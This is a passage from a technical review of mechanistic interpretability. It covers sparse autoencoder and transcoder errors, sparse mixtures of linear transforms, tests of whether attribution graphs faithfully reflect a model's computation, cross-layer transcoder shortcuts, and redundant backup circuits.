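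The nonlinear error also matters for the model's predictions. Adding back one part of the error at a time improved the predictions roughly in proportion to each part's size.

Engels and colleagues improved on the encoder by searching, for each activation, for a better combination of the dictionary's existing features, using the same number of them. This lowered the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. Features from the preceding layer and from the attention and MLP outputs predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so a small part of what one dictionary misses can be traced to features in other dictionaries.

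The SAE can cause nonlinear error, so finding such error doesn't prove that the model represents something nonlinearly. An SAE decides which features are active by applying thresholds or picking the strongest ones, and both operations are nonlinear. If it activates a wrong feature, it adds an error that no matrix can predict from $x$. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their nonlinear error partly depends on the SAE's output.

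Shi and colleagues discuss several other sources of error. Some activity may be dense, meaning that it is spread thinly over very many directions, and a method that allows only a few active features will leave much of it out. To test this idea, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise. The error fell as the $-0.04$ power of dictionary size, compared with $-0.26$ for real activity in GPT-2 small. At those rates, doubling the dictionary lowers the error by less than 3% on noise and by about 16% on real activity. A dense, noise-like component would therefore look almost like a floor on the error. The noise hypothesis predicts the same scaling, but a dense component could still be useful to the model.

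Features may also be curved. If a model represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a curve, a dictionary of straight directions has to cover the curve with many narrow features. A larger dictionary can cover it more finely, so a curve makes the dictionary inefficient but doesn't by itself set a minimum reconstruction error.

A dictionary can miss rare features even when it is large enough to hold every feature. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, using dictionaries that also had 3,200 features. When some features were much more common than others, two kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most common. The best kind of SAE found 43%. A dictionary can explain most of the variance and still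 lack most of the features, so the reconstruction error understates how much is missing.

### Do the findings apply to transcoders?

Most of this evidence comes from SAEs, while attribution graphs usually rely on transcoders. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature in an MLP typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder approximates what those neurons compute, so its errors include inaccuracies in that computation as well as concepts missing from its features.

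The split into linear and nonlinear error therefore means something different for a transcoder. An SAE should return its input unchanged, which is a linear operation, so it makes sense to link linear error with missing directions. A transcoder imitates an MLP, which is nonlinear, so lacking one ordinary feature can leave an error that no linear function of the MLP's input predicts. A large nonlinear share of the error wouldn't be evidence of something that sparse features can't express.

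The linear part of the error would be the easiest to remove, but when researchers tried linear skip connections on GPT-2, the replacement score didn't improve. At least in that model, the error that a linear path can capture doesn't seem to cause the graphs to fail.

The removal test carries over more directly, because the replacement model is the original model with all transcoder errors removed. Removing them changed the 18-layer model's most likely token on half of the fairly hard test prompts. Marks and colleagues found removal less disruptive at MLP outputs, where transcoder errors occur, but the replacement model removes the errors at every layer at once. Together, the errors clearly matter, but it is unclear how much more they matter than random changes of the same size, because the published match rate has no such baseline.

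### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

If sparse features fit some of the computation poorly, researchers need a different building block. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic proposed one in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025). They argue that transcoders "shatter" computation into extremely small pieces. For addition, transcoders learned a lookup table with separate features for cases such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which is one of 55 possible pairs of final digits.

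A model might instead represent the final digits as ten points on a circle. Adding 6 would then mean rotating six tenths of the way round, whatever the other digit is. Ten rotations, one for each digit, could replace all 55 entries in the table. A transcoder feature can't rotate anything because it always writes in the same direction and varies only the strength.

A sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT) uses small matrices instead of fixed vectors. Compare the two, leaving out the transcoder's constant output bias:

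$$\text{transcoder: } \hat{y} = \sum_i \phi(e_i \cdot x - b_i)\, d_i \qquad\quad \text{MOLT: } \hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x$$

In both, the function $\phi$ keeps most units at zero on any given token. When a transcoder feature is active, it writes its decoder vector $d_i$. When a transform is active, it applies the matrix $U_t V_t$ to the input, so its output depends on all of $x$. The matrices have low rank, so $V_t$ first compresses $x$ to a short list of numbers (32 to 512 in the best version for Claude 3.5 Haiku). Training works as it does for a transcoder, with a penalty on active transforms that grows with the size of their matrices.

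On Haiku's middle layer, MOLTs reconstructed the MLP output much better than transcoders with the same number of parameters and active units. The smallest MOLTs beat transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Under the experiment's scaling rule, this means that a MOLT with as many parameters as a transcoder of roughly 300,000 features did better than a transcoder of about 10 million features. The transcoders' error also seemed to level off at high compute, as expected under the third hypothesis, though Lindsey and colleagues say this may be due to poor tuning.

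MOLTs also responded to small changes in the input more like the original MLP, in a test on the 18-layer model. Mathematics explains part of the advantage. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix that describes how each output changes with each input. For a transcoder it is

$$J = \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \phi'(e_i \cdot x - b_i)\; d_i\, e_i^{T}$$

Each active feature contributes a rank-one term, so a transcoder with 10 active features can respond to changes in at most 10 independent directions. A sparse transcoder of any size therefore cannot reproduce an MLP that makes small adjustments in hundreds of directions at once, which gives "inexpressible computation" a precise meaning. Ten active transforms of rank 32 can respond to changes in up to 320 directions.

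The comparison counts an active transform and an active feature as one unit each, which favors MOLTs. With the published mix of ranks, the average transform has rank 83 and about as many parameters as 83 transcoder features. Ten active transforms are fewer things to label than 100 active features, but each transform does far more and may be harder to understand.

Lindsey and colleagues could easily see when a transform is active, such as on full stops or Spanish text, but found it difficult to see what it does. They tried to describe each transform by the pairs of SAE features it connects most strongly, but the results were hard to interpret. Attribution graphs, in which the nodes are SAE features and the transforms label the edges between them, helped more. Some transforms performed interpretable computations. Others were active on common words such as "is" and explained little, or repeated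 what the features already showed, as when a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

The method makes the MLP's computation easier to reconstruct, but it moves part of the error into the SAEs that the graph now uses for its nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest breaking these SAE errors down into features from the previous layer, each paired with a transform applied to it. A concept too rare for the dictionary might be a common feature changed by a common transform. They hadn't tried this, and they describe the whole method as preliminary. They give no completeness or replacement scores, so we don't know whether the lower reconstruction error makes graphs more complete.

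Lindsey and colleagues also discuss a very similar design, the Mixture of Decoders, which *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) introduced at about the same time. Its matrices have full rank, and it saves parameters by sharing them between transforms. They suspect that low-rank matrices will have narrower and more interpretable roles, but had not compared the two designs thoroughly.

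### Splitting the weights or changing the model

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of imitating its activity. It aims to split the weights into simple components, with only a few needed on any given input. If the components add up exactly to the original weights, no error node is needed.

Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 version by Bushnaq and colleagues, who split about 28 million parameters of a small four-layer language model into 38,912 components. When they made between half and four times as many components available, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the transcoders they compared, the number of working features grew with the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues take this difference as a sign that their method splits concepts less than transcoders do.

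This method has a similar problem with the remainder. A readable explanation has to leave out the components that seem unimportant on a given prompt, and the method requires that removing any combination of them leave the output unchanged. The researchers ran an automated search of 320 steps and found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. They have tested the method only on a small model, with about 67 million parameters in total.

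*Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* instead proposes building language models with more readable MLP layers from the start. Each layer contains a large pool of linear neurons, and a gating network activates only a tiny fraction of them. With equal training compute, these models predicted text better than models with ordinary MLP layers. In a small case study, the neurons formed groups with related meanings, and interventions showed that they contributed to recalling facts. The researchers read these circuits without training a replacement, so there was no reconstruction error. But the approach requires training a new model, so it can't reduce the error nodes in graphs of Haiku or any other existing model.

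## Whether the model uses the paths that the graph shows

An attribution graph with no error nodes can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer. The graph shows the steps of the replacement model, whose transcoder was trained only to match the model's MLP outputs and may compute them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a transcoder with zero error on its training data could compute a different function from the model, and the difference might appear only on unusual inputs.

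They call the missing property mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement model responds to changes in the same way as the original. The faithfulness score that Marks and colleagues gave their circuits instead measures how well a circuit performs a task on its own.

### A transcoder that memorises what the model doesn't

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to identifying a sorting algorithm from its output, which can't be done because many different algorithms produce the same sorted list. A transcoder has less freedom than a sorting algorithm because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer, not just its final answer. But Olah constructed a simple case in which a transcoder still learns the wrong mechanism.

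The layer in his example computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so one term handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it learned almost exactly these features. He then made 5% of the training data the same input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activated on this input and produced all three outputs at once.

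The original layer has no such mechanism. The transcoder learned it because training penalises active features, and one memorised feature incurs a smaller penalty than three ordinary ones. Memorisation increased with more repetition and with a stronger sparsity penalty.

The two mechanisms give the same output for the repeated input but respond differently to a change. If we raise the first number from 1 to 1.1, the original layer raises only the first output, while the memorised feature raises all three. This difference shows up in the Jacobian, so Olah tried adding a penalty for any mismatch between the two Jacobians, which largely removed the memorised feature. He presents this result as preliminary and doesn't think a perfect match is desirable, since some of a real layer's Jacobian is probably a side effect of superposition.

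*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares Jacobians in real models, using six transcoders for versions of Gemma 3 with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In late layers, the transcoders' alignment with the original was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of a sparse selection of the model's own neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. All of the transcoders' alignment seemed to come from features that correspond to neurons. By this measure, graphs made from neurons may be more faithful than graphs made from transcoder features, even if they are harder to read.

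### Copenhagen and Denmark

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in a loop, while the CLT graph has Copenhagen features in layer 1 and no such loop. The two graphs therefore imply different results if we suppress the Denmark features halfway through the model. If the PLT graph is right, Copenhagen's representation in later layers should weaken, because the Denmark features help sustain it. If the CLT graph is right, the representation should stay the same, because the features in layer 1 supply it directly. Ameisen and colleagues don't establish whether the original model contains the loop. If it does, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt, even if little of its graph comes from error nodes.

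### How researchers test a path

To check a graph, researchers change features in the original model and see whether later features and the output respond as expected. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and MLP outputs.
2. Choose a feature and a new activation for it, such as zero or the negative of its original value.
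3. Choose a range of layers. Adjust the recorded MLP output of each layer in the range by the change in what the feature writes there.
4. Hold the MLP outputs in the range at these adjusted values and let the model compute the later layers itself, with attention still frozen.
5. Compare the resulting features and output probabilities with the original ones.

If the feature's activation changes from $a$ to $a'$, the third step sets the MLP output of each layer $\ell$ in the range to

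$$y^{\ell}_{\text{new}} = y^{\ell} + (a' - a)\,W_{dec}^{s \to \ell}$$

where $W_{dec}^{s \to \ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer.

Holding the layers' outputs fixed during an intervention prevents double counting. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature in layer 1 may write to layers 2 and 3, but in the original model, layer 3 may produce its part only in response to layer 2's output. If researchers changed both outputs and also let layer 3 respond to the change in layer 2, layer 3's output would include the change twice.

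The disadvantage is that the procedure blocks reactions inside the range, which makes some results uninformative. Suppose that feature A excites feature B according to the graph, and that researchers suppress A in all layers up to the one where B reads its input. B's input must then fall by the amount that the direct edge implies, because researchers calculate the edge and the intervention from the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and frozen attention. The experiment would confirm the edge from A to B even if the original model never used it.

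The effects on C and the answer are the real test, because the original model's own MLPs determine what happens after the range ends. Ameisen and colleagues call these "knock-on effects". They also describe iterative patching, which uses the replacement model to recalculate the features inside the range. The replacement model's errors can then cascade, and they consider this method less suitable for checking a graph.

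In the case studies, the knock-on effects were usually in the expected direction. For "36+59=", Haiku normally answers 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, it confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it kept the 9 in the tens place but added the final digit 9 to itself (9 + 9 = 18). By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly showed that separate paths handle the final digit and the rough size of the sum, but it wasn't precise enough to predict every answer.

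These case studies are also fairly lenient tests. The researchers typically changed whole supernodes instead of single features, checked only the direction of the effect, and tried several layer ranges before using the one with the largest effect. The experiments also froze attention, so they can't detect any influence a feature has by changing where the model attends.

### How well the graph predicts the effects

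Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on their 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn, holding the MLP outputs fixed from that feature's layer to two layers above it. They compared the influence shown in the graph between each pair of features with the actual change in the later feature, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72.

This correlation compares rankings. With $n$ pairs and no ties, it is

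$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a pair's rank by influence and its rank by measured effect. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and 0 means no tendency to agree. So pairs with more influence in the graph usually had larger effects in the model, but we can't conclude that 72% of the edges are correct. The test ignores whether an effect was positive or negative, and a prediction could be ten times too large without affecting the ranking. Some pairs also have direct connections inside the fixed range, where agreement is nearly automatic. A correlation calculated only from knock-on effects would be more informative and could be lower.

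A second test compares the two models as a whole. The researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then subtracted the unchanged run from each. This gives two vectors, $u$ for the change in the replacement model and $v$ for the change in the original. They compared the vectors' directions using cosine similarity and their overall difference using normalised squared error:

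$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\lVert u - v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

One layer after the intervention, the similarity was about 0.8 and the error about 0.4. These figures fit together neatly. If two vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error is $2(1 - 0.8) = 0.4$. Rescaling $u$ could reduce it only to $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. At this point, then, the replacement model seems to get the size of the response about right, but its direction is off by roughly 37 degrees. (The published figures are averages, so this is only approximate.)

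The discrepancies compound in later layers. The direction gets gradually less accurate, while the size can end up far off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a large change to the residual stream also increases the number the model divides it by, which limits the change. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the old number, so it lacks this limit.

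Larger dictionaries increased the errors in size and seemed to slightly increase the errors in direction. But they also raise the completeness and replacement scores, so a more complete graph isn't necessarily more faithful. Errors also compound, which makes long paths less trustworthy than short ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

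### Why features had to go below zero

If a feature causes an answer, setting it to zero should weaken that answer. But Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed meaningfully. When they added a feature that wasn't active on the prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than it normally gets.

The researchers suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. The transcoder may have failed to capture some of the computation, leaving it in error nodes, and similar features outside the supernode may have the same effect as those inside it. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature may also write to layers beyond the patched range.

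Suppose the Texas step adds 10 to the logit for "Austin", but the Texas supernode accounts for only 4 of that within the patched range. Setting the supernode to zero leaves the other 6, which may be enough to keep "Austin" as the answer. To cancel the whole step, researchers would have to set the supernode's features to −1.5 times their original values, so that they contribute −6 and offset the other 6.

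Negative values make the evidence weaker, however, because a transcoder feature is never negative on a real prompt. The experiment therefore puts the model in a state that the transcoder can't represent. It shows that the model is sensitive to the feature's direction, but not that the feature's normal activity was decisive. As in Birardi and Paulo's swap tests, the experiment needs a comparison with random features.

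### An incentive to skip steps

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue that CLT training systematically favours failures like the Copenhagen example. Their argument appeared in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a LessWrong post from a one-week research sprint. The website of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, also lists a paper with the same title.

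Their argument starts from the fact that a shallow network can often imitate a deep one. In a CLT, an early feature can write directly to any later layer, so the CLT can imitate a computation with several steps by going straight from the input to the result. A shallow imitation usually needs many more features, but the training penalty depends on how many features are active on each token, not on how many exist. A large lookup table therefore incurs only a small penalty if one or two of its entries are active at a time.

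Writing to additional layers is also cheap. TopK training counts only active features, so once a feature is active, its extra decoder vectors cost nothing. JumpReLU training, as Ameisen and colleagues do it, penalises the combined length of the decoder vectors. If a feature writes to $N$ layers with vectors $w_1, \dots, w_N$ of equal length, this is

$$\sqrt{\lVert w_1\rVert^2 + \cdots + \lVert w_N\rVert^2} = \sqrt{N}\,\lVert w_1\rVert$$

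Writing to nine layers therefore counts as 3 units, while nine separate features would count as 9. The training objective doesn't reward keeping the intermediate steps, so the CLT should tend to learn the shortcut when both reconstruct the outputs equally well.

Lange and colleagues demonstrated this with a two-layer model whose mechanism they had set by hand. It has four inputs, each either 1 or −1, and determines whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Four neurons in the first layer compare the inputs, and one neuron in the second layer combines the results:

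$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

For $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, the neurons $e$ and $g$ are 1, $f$ and $h$ are 0, and $i$ is 1. If only one pair differed, the sum would be 1 and $i$ would be 0.

They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed every output perfectly, but only the PLTs learned the second step. The CLT used no features in the second layer. Instead, eight features in its first layer formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four input combinations that make $i$ equal to 1.

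We can expose the difference by preventing the second layer from reading the first layer's results. In the original model, $i$ then becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$, so the model fails. The CLT predicts no change, because its features compute $i$ directly from the inputs. Yet a graph of either version would have perfect completeness and replacement scores, since there is no reconstruction error.

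### Shortcuts in language models

The evidence from real models is less direct, because nobody knows the correct mechanism in advance. Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on GPT-2 small. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLTs had similar numbers in every layer.

In graphs of Gemma-2-2B made with a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers, whereas with PLTs it accumulated steadily from layer to layer. However, the CLT and the PLTs came from different research groups, so some of the difference may be due to how each group trained them.

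Neither result proves that the CLTs skipped steps. CLTs are supposed to represent a concept once, in an early layer, when later layers only repeat or amplify it, and this also concentrates activity in early layers. To test whether a CLT has merged a repeated concept or skipped a step, Lange and colleagues suggest blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive if both layers contribute independently to the same concept, but fail if the second layer transforms the first one's result into something new.

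The most detailed example is the MIT licence, a standard software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the PLT graph, one group of features promotes forms of "sell" and another promotes present-tense verbs, so the model seems to combine some memorisation with general knowledge of grammar. In the CLT graph, the important features connect mainly to individual words in the first two layers, which suggests pure memorisation.

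The present-tense features aren't specific to this licence. They were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts. Steering them changed "sell" to "selling", and it had a similar effect on an invented licence. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Together, these results are good evidence that the CLT left out a representation that can affect the model's output. But Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the model might use a lookup table here, in which case the PLTs would have added intermediate structure that plays little part in the answer.

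### The case for CLTs

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) aren't a safe standard for judging cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Olah's transcoder imitates a single layer, as a PLT does, so memorisation of this kind can affect PLTs too. PLTs' longer paths also break more easily.

If CLTs skipped steps much more than PLTs do, they would probably respond to changes less like the original model does. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, both were about equally accurate in the direction of their responses. The PLTs had a lower squared error one layer after a change, but in the largest versions, their errors accumulated slightly faster over several layers than the CLTs' errors did. This kind of test would have detected the shortcut in Lange and colleagues' toy model, so severe skipping is probably not the norm in the 18-layer model. It could still happen on particular prompts without changing the average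 much.

Zhuo and colleagues found partial support for the argument in Qwen3-8B-Base. Early layers had more active features than their low reconstruction error would suggest, with 13.8 in the third layer, and the researchers cite Lange and colleagues to explain this. But across layers 5 to 27, the number of features closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. Their JumpReLU version also used the most features in the middle of the model. Early features seem to reconstruct some of the later layers' output, but the CLTs didn't concentrate their features in the first few layers.

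CLTs can keep an intermediate step, since the Texas features in the Dallas graph come from a CLT and Lindsey and colleagues' interventions supported their role. The argument about shortcuts casts more doubt on the graph's direct route from Dallas to Austin. A CLT could produce that edge by merging part of the route through Texas, so the edge isn't strong evidence that Haiku memorised the association.

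In the comments on the post, one reader argued that faithfulness matters only if an unfaithful circuit leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. Lange replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input but compute it differently, just as a program can multiply by repeated addition or by the method children learn at school. The reader's standard is reasonable for predicting outputs, but finding out whether a model reasoned or recalled an answer requires knowing the actual steps. The toy CLT also wrongly predicts the effect of an intervention, even without new inputs.

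Another reader objected that the licence example might show only that this CLT happened to miss a feature. Lange answered that the training objective makes such omissions likely in general, and that the team was working on more cases. One example isn't enough to settle this, and the evidence from Qwen suggests that the effect is stronger in some CLTs than in others.

The researchers' preferred remedy is to penalise each decoder vector separately, so that writing to nine layers adds nine units of penalty. They hadn't tested it, but a commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The reduced penalty on extra decoder vectors may therefore not be the main cause of the imbalance. Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In a model with 80 layers, limiting each feature to five layers would cut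 the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400. Training would take much less compute, but a long computation could still lose steps within each group of five layers.

### When either of two routes is enough

Even if a graph is correct, an intervention can seem to contradict it. Models often have several ways to do the same thing, so removing one may change very little. A LessWrong post by Niels and Iván illustrates this with a model in which one component, B1, does a job and keeps a backup, B2, switched off. If someone removes B1, B2 takes over.

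| Components left in the model | Score on the task |
|---|---|
| A, B1 and B2 | 1 |
| A and B1 | 1 |
| A and B2 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 |

Removing B1 from the full model leaves the score at 1, so B1 isn't necessary. But A and B1 together are sufficient for a perfect score, and the model normally uses B1. Removing both B1 and B2 is the only way to see that the second job matters. If B1 and B2 were features, an attribution graph would correctly show B1 and leave out the inactive B2. A researcher who removed B1 and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the graph was unfaithful.

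Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe such cases using three kinds of logic gate. At an AND gate, a component needs all of its inputs. At an OR gate, any one is enough. At an ADDER gate, each input adds its own share. The paper compares two interventions. Noising starts with a normal run and replaces one input with its value from an altered prompt. Denoising starts with the altered prompt and restores one input to its normal value.

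| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little effect |
| OR | Little effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Partial effect | Partial effect |

Noising therefore tends to miss OR gates, and denoising tends to miss AND gates. The smallest circuit that can do a task includes every input to its AND gates but only one input to each OR gate. The smallest set of connections whose removal stops the model from doing the task includes every input to the OR gates but only one input to each AND gate. So a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity can pick out different circuits in the same model, and both can be correct.

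Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task Franco and colleagues studied. They classified a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising detected it, an OR gate if only denoising did, and an ADDER gate if both did. They then removed one or two inputs to the same component. Removing one input to an OR gate had little effect. Removing two inputs to an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, but for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The classification depends on finding about the same number of connections with each method, since otherwise some ADDER gates look like AND or OR gates.

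Using noising and denoising together produced circuits whose removal damaged the model more, as one would expect if they included more of the backup routes. On their own, these circuits did the task no better, but they varied less between runs. With one search method and circuits of 5,000 connections, two runs of the noising search disagreed on about 510 more connections, on average, than two runs of the combined search. When either of two routes is enough, a search that keeps only one may keep a different one each time.

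These circuits consist of attention heads and MLP layers, not transcoder features, but removing a single feature can also have surprisingly little effect. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) removed CLT features one at a time and found that most removals had no measurable effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had one. The paper attributes this to robustness and redundancy, although some of the features may have played no part in the answer. Removing features individually can't distinguish these explanations.

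Redundancy may also have lowered the correlation of 0.72, because that test removed features one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues note that initially inactive components could compensate for a removal and reduce its effect. Researchers would have to remove features in combination to detect this, which is as impractical here as in the search for suppressed features.

Supernodes, which group similar features, make the problem easier. Chen and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the inputs to an OR gate almost always had the same function, while the inputs to an AND gate often had different functions. If transcoder features follow the same pattern, suppressing a whole supernode should suppress many of the backups that are active on the prompt. It would still not suppress a backup like B2, which becomes active only after the intervention.
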